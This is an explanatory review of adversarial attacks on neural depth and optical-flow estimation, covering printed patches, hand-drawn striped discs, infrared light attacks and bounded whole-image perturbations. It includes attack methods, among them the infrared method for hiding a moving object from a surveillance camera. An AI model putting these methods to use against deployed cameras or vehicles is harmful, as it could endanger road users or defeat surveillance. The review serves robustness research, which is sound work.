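# Adversarial attacks on monocular depth and optical-flow estimation

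## How depth and motion are estimated from images, and how attacks are measured

Monocular depth estimation predicts, from a single image, how far the surface shown at each pixel is from the camera. Optical flow is the 2D displacement of each pixel between two consecutive video frames. Neural networks now estimate both, and a car, drone or robot can use their output to judge where an obstacle is and how it moves, without a laser scanner or a second camera. An adversarial attack on such a network is a change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, optimized to make the estimate wrong. Research on adversarial attacks started with image classifiers and reached optical flow in 2019, when *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues) showed that a small pasted or printed pattern could corrupt the output of several flow networks.

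### Why one image does not fix depth

A pinhole camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, maps a point at sideways position X and distance Z to the image position f·X/Z. Doubling both X and Z leaves that position unchanged, so a street and a half-size model of it can produce the same photograph. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the simpler example of a picture of a blank wall, which may be 1 m or 5 m away.

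An unknown focal length makes depth more ambiguous. Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, state this classical ambiguity exactly. They show that a photograph zoomed by a factor s is identical, pixel for pixel, to an unzoomed photograph of the same scene squashed by s along the viewing direction. For example, a 4.5 m car photographed at a zoom of 2 looks the same as a 2.25 m car of normal width photographed without zoom. The two can be told apart only by knowing how long cars usually are, or which corners are usually square.

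Networks therefore lean on regularities in their training data. On the road two of these matter most. One is apparent size: an object of real height H that spans p pixels lies at Z = f·H/p, which helps only if the network has some idea of H. The other is the height in the image at which an object meets the ground. Suppose a camera sits at height h above a flat road, the horizon falls on image row y0, and the object touches the road at row y, counting rows downward. Similar triangles then give

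Z = f·h/(y − y0).

With f = 720 px, h = 1.65 m and a contact point 60 px below the horizon, the object is 720 × 1.65/60 = 19.8 m away. If something causes the network to estimate 45 px instead, the computed distance is 26.4 m, a third too far. The same pixel error causes a larger distance error at long range, because the distance error per pixel is roughly Z²/(f·h), which is about 0.33 m at 19.8 m and about 3 m at 60 m.

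In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested whether four networks (MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner) estimate an object's distance from its size in the image or from where it touches the ground. They cut cars out of images from KITTI, a driving dataset with laser-measured distances, and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI images at one to three times the original distance. In one set of images, both size and ground contact changed with distance, as they would in reality; in the other two sets, only one cue changed. When only the ground contact moved, the networks' estimates still roughly followed the distance, with some over- or underestimation. When only the size changed, the distance estimates of all four networks stayed the same.

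The flat-road relation also needs the horizon, which the networks tracked imprecisely. In unmodified KITTI images, the horizon in MonoDepth's depth map moved by only 0.60 px for each pixel of true movement. At that rate, if the car's nose dips in the example above and the whole scene shifts up by 10 px, the estimated horizon moves up by only 6 px, which gives a gap of 56 px and a distance of 21.2 m. MonoDepth also depended on a dark lower edge, probably because nearly every car in KITTI has a shadow under it. In the depth map, a pasted fridge and a pasted dog blended into the road until van Dijk and de Croon drew a black shadow beneath them, whereas a white edge on a test shape, with similar contrast to the road, did not work. The lower edge is therefore an obvious target for an attacker who wants to change a car's estimated depth.

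It is less clear how far this applies to current models. A 2023 follow-up, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the tests on DPT, a transformer-based depth network. DPT still relied on ground contact, but less heavily. It also used object size, was less affected by camera pitch, and detected the fridge without a shadow. These differences may not come from the architecture, because DPT was also trained on a much broader set of images. In *DepthCues* (2024), Danier, Aygün and colleagues trained small classifiers and regressors on the frozen internal features of 20 large vision models to test whether six human depth cues could be recovered from them. Depth Anything V2, a depth network trained on very large image collections, ranked first, though no model did best on every cue. However, a model doesn't necessarily use a cue to estimate depth just because the cue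 can be recovered from its features.

Noor and Arifin come closer to the output itself. Enlarging the central crop of a photograph moves nothing in the scene, yet Depth Anything V2 shrank its distances in proportion to s^−0.95, almost exactly as if the camera had moved forward. Zooming enlarges the object and the gap between its ground contact and the horizon by the same factor, so the result is what either cue would predict and cannot tell them apart. (By the preprint's own statement, language-model agents wrote and ran the experiment code with limited direction, and the authors checked the results.)

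### Metric and relative depth, measured and unmeasured training

A metric depth model outputs depth in meters. A relative model outputs depth up to an unknown multiplier or, in the looser "affine-invariant" version, up to an unknown multiplier and an added constant (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, in their survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*). If only the multiplier is unknown, the output can show that a van is twice as far away as a car, but not how far away either one is.

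Getting the multiplier right is still the hard part. Jiang and colleagues ran 11 recent metric architectures on 4,406 everyday images, testing some both with and without the true camera parameters. They counted an image as a failure when fewer than half its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. In 78.8% of all failures, the structure of the scene was intact and only the overall scale was wrong. Focal length is part of the problem. In Noor and Arifin's zoom test, the model Depth Pro stopped shrinking its distances once it received the true camera parameters.

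Supervised training compares each predicted depth map with a measured one, usually from a laser scanner or a depth camera, and penalizes the difference. Self-supervised training needs no depth measurements because it reconstructs one view from another. The network predicts depth for image A, and the training program uses that depth and the camera movement between A and B to compute where each pixel of A should appear in B. The program then rebuilds A from the colors at those positions and compares the result with the original, since wrong depths give wrong colors. With a stereo pair, the known camera offset sets the scale. With ordinary video, a second network usually estimates the movement, and the scale is undetermined because doubling both the depth and the movement rebuilds the same image. Evaluators of such models commonly rescale each prediction so that its median matches the true median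 before scoring it.

All four networks in the 2019 cue experiment relied on where an object touches the ground, and they included ones trained from stereo images, from video and partly from measured depth. This reliance does not seem to come from one training method, but all four networks learned from KITTI, where the road is mostly flat and the camera never changes height.

### Optical flow

Classical flow estimation rests on brightness constancy, the assumption that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. If I(x, y, t) is the brightness of a pixel at time t and (u, v) its displacement by the next frame, then

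I(x, y, t) = I(x + u, y + v, t + 1).

For small movements this reduces to Ix·u + Iy·v + It = 0, where Ix, Iy and It are the rates at which brightness changes across the image and over time. This single equation has two unknowns, u and v, so it determines only the movement across an edge, not along it. This is called the aperture problem. For example, a long straight lane marking that slides along its own length appears to stand still when seen through a small hole. Repeating patterns are also ambiguous, because many candidate matches look equally good. Classical methods resolve these ambiguities by requiring neighboring pixels to move alike.

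Flow networks learn to match locations between frames from examples. Most of these are synthetic because dense true flow is very rare for real scenes. Many networks contain a correlation layer, which computes the dot product of the feature vector at a location in the first frame with the feature vector at each candidate location in the second. This gives one similarity score per candidate. A search range of d pixels in each direction gives (2d + 1)² scores for every location. Later layers turn the scores into a flow vector.

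*A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) sorts optical-flow networks into three families. Encoder-decoder networks such as FlowNetC and FlowNet2 compress the frames into a small grid of features, then expand the result back to full resolution. Each value in the compressed grid has a large receptive field, meaning that a wide area of the input image can influence it. Pyramid networks such as SpyNet and PWC-Net first estimate a coarse flow from shrunken frames. At each finer level, they use the current flow to shift the second frame or its features toward the first, then estimate only the remaining displacement. They can be far smaller than encoder-decoder networks; SpyNet has 1.2 million parameters, while FlowNet2 has 162 million. Recurrent networks, of which RAFT is the best known, compute similarity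 scores at several resolutions and repeatedly update one flow field, each time looking up the scores around the current estimate. GMA adds a step to RAFT that gathers motion information from across the image, which helps where one object hides another.

### What counts as an attack

In image classification the usual question is how small a change can be and still flip the label. A flow or depth map has no label to flip, and a tiny change will rarely produce an arbitrary output, so Schmalfuss and colleagues turn the problem round: fix the set of permitted changes and look for the most damaging one in it. For a flow network F with input frames I1 and I2, the attacker seeks changes δ1 and δ2 that

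minimize L(F(I1 + δ1, I2 + δ2), target), subject to ‖(δ1, δ2)‖ ≤ ε,

with every pixel value kept in the valid range. L measures the distance between the network's output and the output the attacker wants: no motion anywhere, for instance, or the original motion reversed. For a depth network there is one frame, and the target might be "farther away". An untargeted attack has no such goal and simply pushes the output away from what it was. The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the gradient changes the pixels.

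The bound ε can limit different measures of the change to an image. The L0 norm counts changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A patch attack in effect has an L0 bound, since it can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small region. A whole-image perturbation can change every pixel, but only slightly. Either kind can be optimized for one image (image-specific) or for many (universal). Universal attacks are often weaker on any given image because the same pattern has to work on all of them, but an attacker can prepare them in advance.

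A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either query the network and observe its outputs or build the attack on other networks and hope that it transfers. Papers use these terms differently. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, reserves "grey-box" for transfer attacks. Ranjan and colleagues optimized one patch on two networks, tested it on seven methods including those two, and labeled the experiment black-box; strictly, only the other five results are black-box.

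A digital attacker edits the image file or the data stream, while a physical attacker can change only things in the world, such as a poster, a sticker or a lamp. A physical attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite how the camera alters colors. Pasting a patch into recorded frames with correct perspective is still a digital test, though it is more realistic than placing the patch at a random spot.

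To make a patch work under real conditions, attackers optimize it over randomly sampled ones, a technique called expectation over transformation. Ranjan and colleagues drew a pair of frames from about 32,000 unlabeled KITTI frames and pasted the current patch at a random position, with a random rotation of up to 10° and a size change of up to 5%. They then ran the network and adjusted the patch to lower the cosine of the angle between the original flow and the new one. Repeating this many times produces a patch that works on average across positions, rotations and sizes. Attacks meant for printing often also randomize brightness, contrast and viewing angle. The method does not ensure that a patch works outside the sampled range, and Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that such a patch is weaker than the worst case an unconstrained search would find.

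### Error against the truth and change from the unattacked output

Common measures for depth are the mean relative error (the average of |estimate − truth|/truth), the root-mean-square error in meters, and δ1, the share of pixels where the estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. MonoDepth scores 0.124, 6.1 m and 84% on unmodified KITTI images. The standard measure for flow is the endpoint error (EPE), the length in pixels of the difference between the predicted and true vectors, averaged over the image.

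Attack studies also need to measure how much the attack changes the network's output. For depth, this is the depth error, given in meters or as a fraction of the unattacked estimate. For optical flow, it is the flow deviation, the average endpoint error between the outputs before and after the attack.

An attack can change a network's output much more than it increases the error against the truth. Suppose a car is 22 m away, the network estimates 19.8 m, and an attack moves the estimate to 26.4 m. The estimate has changed by 6.6 m, but its error has only risen from 2.2 m to 4.4 m. The increase in error can never exceed the change in output, and it can even be negative. Ranjan and colleagues report that patches raised SpyNet's endpoint error on KITTI from 20.26 px to at most 21.22 px. This shows that the patches hardly reduced its accuracy, but not that they hardly changed its output, because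 with a starting error of about 20 px, the output could have changed considerably without increasing the error.

Schmalfuss and colleagues argue for measuring robustness only by flow deviation, which is how much an attack changes the network's predicted flow. They treat accuracy as a separate property that may conflict with robustness. They also argue that altering the frames alters the true flow, which is unknown for a whole-image perturbation. This second objection to using the true values is weaker for a sticker on a parked car, because the sticker doesn't change the car's distance. Deviation also has a flaw as a measure, since a network that reports zero motion for every input gets a perfect score. Whether a car will brake in time depends on the error relative to the true values. Deviation is the better measure of how easily an attacker can steer a network, or, for a targeted attack,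 how close the output came to the target.

Two common ways of reporting depth error can hide an attack. Median alignment removes any error that multiplies the whole depth map by one factor, so an attack that made the entire scene appear 30% farther away would not change the aligned score. Averaging over the image makes local errors look small. If a car fills 2% of the pixels and its estimated distance doubles, the image-wide depth error is only 2%.

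## Printed patches and infrared lights against optical flow

### Patches that reverse the flow

Ranjan and colleagues chose their cosine loss to turn the estimated motion around. If (u, v) is the flow arrow at some pixel of the clean frames and (ũ, ṽ) the arrow there once the patch is in view, the loss is

cos θ = (u·ũ + v·ṽ) / (‖(u, v)‖ · ‖(ũ, ṽ)‖),

averaged over the image. The cosine is 1 if the direction has not changed, 0 if the new arrow stands at a right angle to the old one, and −1 if it points the opposite way. The lengths of the arrows cancel out. If a car moves 10 px to the right, an estimate of 1 px to the left and an estimate of 100 px to the left both score −1. The loss therefore rewards a wrong direction and nothing else, and the very large endpoint errors that some networks produced are a side effect.

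The attack also needs a reference flow from which to push the network's prediction away, but KITTI has true flow for only 200 training pairs. Ranjan and colleagues instead used the network's own output on the clean frames, a "pseudo ground truth" that can be computed for any unlabeled driving video. They used true flow only to measure the endpoint error on the annotated pairs of KITTI 2015. In each pair they pasted the patch at a random position, the same in both frames, so it stood still relative to the camera, like a sticker on the windshield, and the correct flow inside it was zero.

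The attacks used circular patches of four sizes on five networks: the encoder-decoders FlowNetC and FlowNet2, and the pyramid networks SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future, which learns flow without labeled examples. None of the five had been fine-tuned on KITTI, so their errors were high even before the attack. A patch 102 px wide, which covers 2.1% of the frame, raised FlowNetC's endpoint error from 14.56 to 82.41 px and FlowNet2's from 11.90 to 38.57 px. PWC-Net's error rose only from 11.03 to 11.86 px, and Back2Future's from 17.49 to 18.73 px. Even a 25-px patch, 0.1% of the frame, doubled FlowNetC's error to 29.07 px, while a 153-px patch raised PWC-Net's only to 12.52 px.

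Most of the error in the encoder-decoders' flow estimates lay outside the patch. In one example, a patch covering 0.53% of the image disturbed FlowNetC's flow over about half of it. In many cases the motion of whole objects vanished from the flow field. Ranjan and colleagues also measured the error with the patch area excluded. With their universal patch, excluding that area lowered FlowNetC's error only from 86.12 to 80.69 px, and FlowNet2's from 36.13 to 34.18 px. In PWC-Net and Back2Future, the wrong vectors stayed within the patch region. On the road, a pattern on a wall is much more dangerous if it can change the estimated motion of a pedestrian elsewhere in the frame.

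They optimized the universal patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together, and also made its motion more realistic. From KITTI's camera-motion and stereo data, they computed where a patch fixed to the static scene would appear in the second frame, and warped it to fit. The patch barely changed PWC-Net's error (11.03 px before, 11.01 px after), even though it was optimized on that network. It had its largest effect on FlowNetC, which wasn't used in the optimization. This is limited evidence of transfer to an unknown network, because FlowNet2 is a stack of smaller networks that includes a FlowNetC, so the patch had in effect been optimized on a closely related network. The patch also had little effect on the error of two classical methods, EpicFlow (4.52 to 4.66 px) and LDOF (9.20 to 9.17 px).

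### The printed patch and the Zero-Flow test

Ranjan and colleagues then printed the universal patch at eight times its size in the image, placed it in a real scene and filmed it. The patch disrupted FlowNetC's flow estimates whether or not the camera moved, but worked better on FlowNet2 when the camera was moving. The effect disappeared when a person stepped in front of the patch, which ties the failure to the pattern rather than to the room or the lighting. The evidence is limited to recordings without error figures and covers only the two networks that had done worst in the digital test. In a follow-up, *Hidden Patch Attacks for Optical Flow*, Wortman made the patch semi-transparent during training, so that it works on different backgrounds and could be applied to an object as a transparent film.

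Ranjan and colleagues devised the Zero-Flow test to find out what happens inside the networks. They filled an image with random noise, pasted the patch on it and gave the network two identical copies. The correct flow is therefore zero everywhere, and every layer should respond as it does without the patch. In FlowNetC, the response to the patch spread from layer to layer until it covered the whole image at the end of the encoder. The deconvolution layers, which enlarge the compressed features to full resolution, then amplified it strongly, and the final layers turned it into large false motion.

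In PWC-Net, by contrast, the correlation layers showed little activation with or without the patch. The coarse levels wrongly predicted large motion in both cases, but the finer levels corrected most of it. Ranjan and colleagues concluded that the encoder-decoder design makes a network vulnerable and that image pyramids and other classical ideas protect it. Inside FlowNet2, however, the patch seemed to disturb the FlowNetS stages less than the FlowNetC stage, although both are encoder-decoders. This observation, from their appendix, does not fit the conclusion well.

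### Repeating patterns and the correlation layer

FlowNetS and FlowNetC were introduced in the same 2015 paper and differ mainly in that FlowNetS has no correlation layer. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) compared the two to test whether the encoder-decoder architecture causes the vulnerability to patch attacks. An optimized 102-px patch at its most damaging position raised FlowNetC's error from 11.50 to 52.66 px, but FlowNetS's error only from 14.33 to 17.35 px. A plain encoder-decoder without a pyramid can therefore resist the attack. They argue that the decoder may amplify the damage but cannot be its root cause.

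Their next experiment located the fault more directly. They ran FlowNetC with a patch of random noise and stored its internal features. Then they ran it with an adversarial patch of the same size in the same place, replacing the features at one layer at a time with the stored ones. Restoring the output of the correlation layer reduced the error from 25.95 px to 12.67 px, close to the unattacked value. Restoring the features before that layer reduced it to 11.31 px, as expected, since this removes the adversarial pattern before the network compares the frames. Restoring the branch that carries first-frame features around the correlation layer did not reduce the error (28.36 px).

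The optimized patches contain many repeating patterns, and Schrodi and colleagues suspected that these produce false matches in the correlation layer, much as repeating patterns do in classical methods. Suppose a stationary surface has vertical stripes that repeat every 4 positions, and the layer searches 20 positions in each direction. The correct match is at a shift of 0, but the stripes line up equally well at every horizontal shift that is a multiple of 4, from −20 to 20, which gives 11 horizontal matches. Vertical stripes also look the same at every height, so each of these matches is equally good at all 41 vertical shifts. If the stripes fill the search window, 451 of the 41² = 1,681 candidates tie for the top score, and only one is correct. The later layers have to estimate the motion from these tied scores, and in FlowNetC they spread the ambiguous signal into the surroundings.

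If this is right, an attacker should not need any optimization. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of thin black and white vertical stripes and tried it at positions 25 px apart across each image. A 102 px disc raised FlowNetC's error from 11.50 to 23.41 px at the median position and to 46.12 px at the worst one, close to the optimized patch's 52.66 px. Other color pairs also worked, some less well. The effect weakened as the stripes became thicker, fainter or more slanted. This matters for attackers who lack the network's weights, because the pattern requires neither gradients nor queries.

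PWC-Net and RAFT also have correlation layers, but the stripes did not harm their estimates at the median position. RAFT's error fell slightly, from 5.86 to 5.49 px, probably because the patch replaced some difficult pixels with an area of zero motion that RAFT estimated correctly. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the image each feature covers before the network compares the frames. Each feature entering the correlation layer depends on an area of 31 × 31 px in FlowNetC and 106 × 106 px in RAFT, and on 631 × 631 px at PWC-Net's first correlation layer. A 31-px window fits inside a 102-px disc, so many of FlowNetC's features describe only stripes. A 106-px window always includes some of the street around the disc, and the street looks different at every position, which breaks the ties between possible matches.

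The effect of the disc's size fits this account fairly well. A 25-px disc, smaller than FlowNetC's window, left the median error almost unchanged (11.66 px), while discs of 51 and 153 px raised it to 15.81 and 30.97 px. However, the small disc raised the error to 16.66 px at the worst position.

*Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023), a study of methods that remove patches before flow estimation, reports a result that is harder to reconcile with this explanation. A handmade checkerboard patch pasted into KITTI frames changed FlowNetC's flow outside the patch by an average of only 1.19 px, whereas the study's optimized patches changed it by 73.74 px. A checkerboard repeats in both directions and should offer plenty of false matches, so repetition alone evidently does not determine how much damage a pattern does. The checkerboard's strongest repetition runs along the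 diagonals, which may matter because slanted stripes were also the less harmful ones, but neither paper compares the two patterns under the same conditions.

### Enlarging and shrinking the receptive field

Schrodi and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing the networks. In Robust FlowNetC, they replaced the single convolutional layer at each resolution level before FlowNetC's correlation layer with four small ones, which widened the receptive field there from 31 to 103 px. The network's error is 9.95 px without an attack. With the striped 102-px disc, it was 9.60 px at the median position and 13.08 px at the worst one. A patch optimized with a different loss, the squared distance, raised it to 12.54 px. The striped disc is an important check because it was drawn by hand, without using gradients. An optimized attack can fail because the network's gradients are uninformative,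 in which case a better attack could still succeed.

Robust FlowNetC also used a newer training procedure, borrowed from RAFT, which could account for part of its resistance. To separate the effect of training from that of the receptive field, Schrodi and colleagues built variants with receptive fields from 19 to 103 px. The worst-case error generally fell as the field grew, with two local peaks at the variants that kept the older, larger 5 × 5 filters. In another set of variants, they enlarged the field by spacing the filter points farther apart instead of adding layers. This also reduced the effect of the attack, but the variant with the widest spacing had an error of 18.81 px even without an attack, and a patch of plain noise increased its error as much as an adversarial one.

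Conversely, they then made RAFT vulnerable by replacing its encoder with FlowNetC's and removing its context encoder, a separate branch that passes features of the first frame around the correlation step. On clean images, this variant is nearly as accurate as RAFT, with an error of 6.33 px against 5.86 px. With the striped 102-px disc at the worst position, its error was 19.12 px, compared with 8.69 px for the original RAFT. The 153-px disc raised the variant's median error to 9.37 px. RAFT's repeated updates of the flow field, which come after the correlation step, did not make the variant robust.

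However, neither replacing RAFT's encoder nor removing its context encoder had much effect alone. With FlowNetC's encoder and the context encoder still in place, the worst-case error was only 10.50 px. With RAFT's own encoder and no context encoder, it was 10.09 px. A small receptive field seems to be dangerous mainly when the rest of the network has little other information to resolve the ambiguity. RAFT also compares every location with every other one, at several resolutions, so it uses information from a wider area than its encoder alone suggests.

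### An error in preparing the images

While repeating the original experiments, Schrodi and colleagues found that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the input images for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 incorrectly. Both networks were trained on pixel values from 0 to 1 with the average color of the training images subtracted, but the 2019 study used values from −1 to 1. Correcting the scaling reduced the error even without an attack, from 14.52 to 11.50 px for FlowNetC and from 11.82 to 10.07 px for FlowNet2.

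The correction changed the attacked results much more. With a 102-px patch, FlowNet2's error fell from 27.59 to 12.40 px, only about 2 px above its unattacked value. FlowNetC's error fell from 94.51 to 52.66 px with the same patch, and from 197.00 to 51.99 px with a 153-px patch. Of the two networks the 2019 study found vulnerable, both encoder-decoders, only FlowNetC remains so after the correction. Any recordings of FlowNet2 failing in front of the printed patch are equally suspect if they used the same scaling, but the FlowNetC recordings are more believable.

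The attacked errors in the two papers are not directly comparable because Ranjan and colleagues placed each patch at a random position, while Schrodi and colleagues searched a grid of positions in every image and reported the worst. The worst position tends to be where the flow is large, for example on fast-moving objects. Schrodi and colleagues' corrected figures would therefore be even lower at random positions. The difference in placement also explains why PWC-Net looks more vulnerable in the later paper (12.55 to 18.08 px) than in the earlier one (11.03 to 11.86 px). An attacker who puts a poster on a wall cannot choose the worst position in every frame that a passing car records, so the random and median figures better reflect the effect of a printed patch, while the worst-case figures better show how badly a single frame can go wrong.

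Scheurer and colleagues retested the attack on seven networks, including newer ones. For each network, they trained four patches under each of several optimization settings and kept the most damaging setting. They measured flow deviation only outside the patch. The table lists their results beside the earlier ones, for patches of 100 or 102 px.

| Network | Endpoint error before and after, random position (Ranjan and colleagues) | Endpoint error before and after, worst position (Schrodi and colleagues) | Flow deviation outside the patch (Scheurer and colleagues) |
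|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 → 82.41 px | 11.50 → 52.66 px | 73.74 px |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 → 38.57 px | 10.07 → 12.40 px | – |
| FlowNetS | – | 14.33 → 17.35 px | – |
| SpyNet | 20.26 → 21.22 px | 24.26 → 27.47 px | 1.48 px |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 → 11.86 px | 12.55 → 18.08 px | 2.17 px |
| Robust FlowNetC | – | 9.95 → 12.54 px | 1.78 px |
| RAFT | – | 5.86 → 8.48 px | 0.33 px |
| GMA | – | – | 0.56 px |
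| FlowFormer | – | – | 0.57 px |

In the retest, RAFT, GMA and the transformer-based FlowFormer estimated zero motion for the stationary patch and left the surrounding flow nearly intact. In SpyNet, PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC, some error spread into the area around the patch. The whole flow field collapsed only in FlowNetC. FlowNetC's error without an attack was 15.42 px in this study, compared with 11.50 px in the corrected tests of Schrodi and colleagues, so the ranking of the networks is more reliable than the exact 73.74 px figure.

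A wide receptive field does not protect against every attack. Schrodi and colleagues themselves steered Robust FlowNetC, PWC-Net and RAFT toward false flow fields with small changes to every pixel of a known image pair.

### Infrared lights on a moving object

A patch confuses the search for matching points without changing the object's brightness. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead targets brightness constancy, the assumption behind that search that a point stays equally bright from one frame to the next. The attacker owns the moving object and wants its motion to disappear from the flow field, for example to evade a surveillance camera. Infrared lights on the object's surface change brightness between frames. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it, so the same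 point on the object looks bright in one frame and dark in the next.

The test rig was a small track with a plastic plate that carried nine infrared lights, a microcontroller, and a camera recording 30 frames per second. Four adjustable lamps in a dark enclosure provided the ambient light. The attack targeted PWC-Net and RAFT, two networks that had resisted patch attacks well.

Gradients cannot pass through real lights and a real camera, so You and colleagues searched by trial and error. The plate stopped at each position on the track while a genetic algorithm tried brightness settings for the nine lights. Each setting was tested with the real lights, the camera and the flow network, and the algorithm kept and recombined the settings with the best scores. Settings scored higher for a blank flow field, a high value on a second measure that You and colleagues describe as disorder in the flow,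 and a large brightness difference between consecutive frames. The search takes far longer than the 33 milliseconds between two frames, so they recorded the successful sequences and trained a very small network to produce the next brightness setting from the previous one. That network receives no image, so it cannot adjust if the distance or the ambient light changes during the attack.

You and colleagues report two scores of their own, both between 0 and 1, instead of endpoint error or flow deviation. Average invisibility approaches 1 as the flow field becomes blank. Average imperceptibility is 1 minus the variance of the flow within small windows, so a high value means smooth flow. They interpret a high value as chaotic flow that hides the true motion, but chaotic flow has a high variance and therefore a low score. A blank field has zero variance and scores 1, so both scores mainly measure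 how much of the motion has vanished.

Only one of their tables includes values without the attack. These are needed for comparison because most of the picture does not move, which makes the invisibility score high even without an attack. After 12 update steps, RAFT's score was 0.820 without the attack and 0.919 with it. If the score falls in proportion to the average amount of flow, the attack removed a little over half of the estimated motion (0.099 of the 0.180 that separated the score from 1). After 15 steps, the scores were 0.814 and 0.912, so more refinement did not overcome the attack.

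The attack weakened as the object moved faster. Between 6 and 33 cm per second, the invisibility score under attack fell from 0.929 to 0.838 for RAFT and from 0.932 to 0.842 for PWC-Net. There are no scores without the attack for comparison, and faster objects produce more flow anyway, so part of the decline may be unrelated to the lights. Still, 0.838 is not far above the 0.820 that RAFT scored without an attack in the refinement test, and 33 cm per second is only about 1.2 km/h. Distance had little consistent effect between 30 and 120 cm. Ambient light mattered more, and the attack worked best at intermediate levels. In the dimmest conditions, the networks could hardly follow the plate even without an attack, and in the brightest, the lamps drowned out the infrared light.

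The experiments show that changing lights can suppress the estimated motion of a slow, flat object about a meter away, indoors, in front of a camera that records infrared. They did not include a vehicle, a street or daylight, and an infrared filter on the camera would block the light. It is unclear how much the optimization contributes. Leaving out the most important of the score's three parts, which rewards a brightness difference between frames, lowered the invisibility score by about 3%. A simple flicker, with all nine lights on in one frame and off in the next, might achieve much of the same effect, but You and colleagues did not test one.

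## Bounded whole-image perturbations against optical flow

A patch leaves most of the image untouched, so a network with a wide receptive field can use the surroundings to find the right match. An attacker who can slightly change every pixel leaves no intact surroundings to use. Schmalfuss and colleagues designed the Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) for this case. It is a worst-case test rather than a realistic attack, because the attacker has the network's weights and directly edits the pixel values of both frames before the network processes them.

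### Two measures and one bound

PCFA is a targeted attack under a fixed bound, and Schmalfuss and colleagues measure its result in two ways. They define attack strength as the average endpoint error between the attacked flow and the target, so a low value means a strong attack. They define adversarial robustness as the flow deviation, so a high value means a fragile network. For example, if a network estimates a motion of 10 px to the right, the target is zero, and the attack changes the estimate to 3 px to the left, the attack misses its target by 3 px but changes the estimate by 13 px. Flow deviation alone would not distinguish an attack that scatters the flow at random from one that moves it toward the target.

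The bound limits the L2 norm of the change over both frames together:

‖(δ1, δ2)‖₂ ≤ ε·√(2IC),

where I is the number of pixels in a frame, C is the number of color channels, and color values run from 0 to 1. Since 2IC is the number of values the attacker can change, ε is the root-mean-square change per value, whatever the size of the image. A KITTI frame of 1242 × 375 px has 465,750 pixels. Two such frames in color contain 2,794,500 values, and the square root of that is about 1,672. With ε = 0.005, the setting in most of the experiments, the total norm can reach about 8.4. Spread evenly, this changes each value by 0.5% of the color range, or 1.3 of 255 brightness levels. An L2 bound also allows an attacker to concentrate the change, and the same budget would be enough to turn 11 black pixels white in both frames.

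PCFA enforces the bound with a penalty term. It minimizes

L(attacked flow, target) + μ·max(0, ‖(δ1, δ2)‖₂ − ε·√(2IC)).

The penalty is zero within the bound and grows in proportion to the excess. With a very large μ (500,000 in most of the experiments), the penalty for exceeding the bound outweighs the gain to the attack. Schmalfuss and colleagues compare the squared norms in their code because the norm itself has no usable derivative where the perturbation is zero.

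The attacked color values must also stay between 0 and 1. Earlier attacks on flow networks clipped any value that left this range. PCFA can instead optimize an unrestricted number w for each color value and compute the attacked value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1 because tanh lies between −1 and 1. The perturbation is the difference between the attacked and original values. For each pair of frames, PCFA takes 20 steps of L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and can therefore choose better steps than plain gradient descent.

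### Choosing a loss for the zero-flow target

Most of the experiments use the zero-flow target, which is the same for every image. The cosine loss from the patch attack cannot work with this target, because a zero vector has no direction. Both the dot product and the product of the lengths are zero for every estimate, so the optimizer gets no gradient and the perturbation keeps its starting value.

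Schmalfuss and colleagues confirmed this on RAFT. With the cosine loss, the flow stayed an average of 32.37 px from the zero-flow target, which must be the average length of RAFT's unattacked flow vectors on these images. With the endpoint error as the loss and the same ε of 0.005, the distance fell to 3.54 px, so the attack removed about 89% of the estimated motion. The mean squared error was less effective, leaving a distance of 7.46 px. Clipping was less effective than the change of variables for both of these losses.

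Attacks using the cosine loss also failed to reach the reversed flow, the target for which that loss was chosen. Before the attack, the distance to this target is twice the average vector length, or 64.7 px. The endpoint-error loss reduced the distance to 18.84 px, while the cosine loss increased it to 86.00 px with the change of variables and 129.44 px with clipping. Since the cosine loss does not depend on vector length, many vectors presumably reversed direction but grew far too long.

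### Image-specific and universal perturbations

At ε = 0.05, an average color change of 5%, PCFA erased nearly all the predicted motion in the example flow fields. At ε = 0.005, it brought all five tested networks within 5 px of zero flow, provided the attacker optimized a new perturbation for each pair of frames. The table gives the KITTI results at this smaller ε. The last column is for a patch 102 px wide, which has no limit on average color change.

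| Network | Distance from zero flow, image-specific perturbation | Distance from zero flow, universal perturbation | Flow deviation, universal perturbation on new images | Flow deviation, universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 3.22 px | 22.03 px | 3.29 px | 0.99 px |
| SpyNet | 4.54 px | 14.57 px | 2.25 px | 1.38 px |
| PWC-Net | 4.28 px | 19.13 px | 2.99 px | 1.37 px |
| RAFT | 3.76 px | 28.88 px | 3.52 px | 0.76 px |
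| GMA | 3.59 px | 28.49 px | 3.81 px | 0.95 px |

The universal perturbation left RAFT's flow 28.88 px from zero, with about 89% of the motion remaining. These runs used clipping, so the image-specific value for RAFT is 3.76 px rather than 3.54 px.

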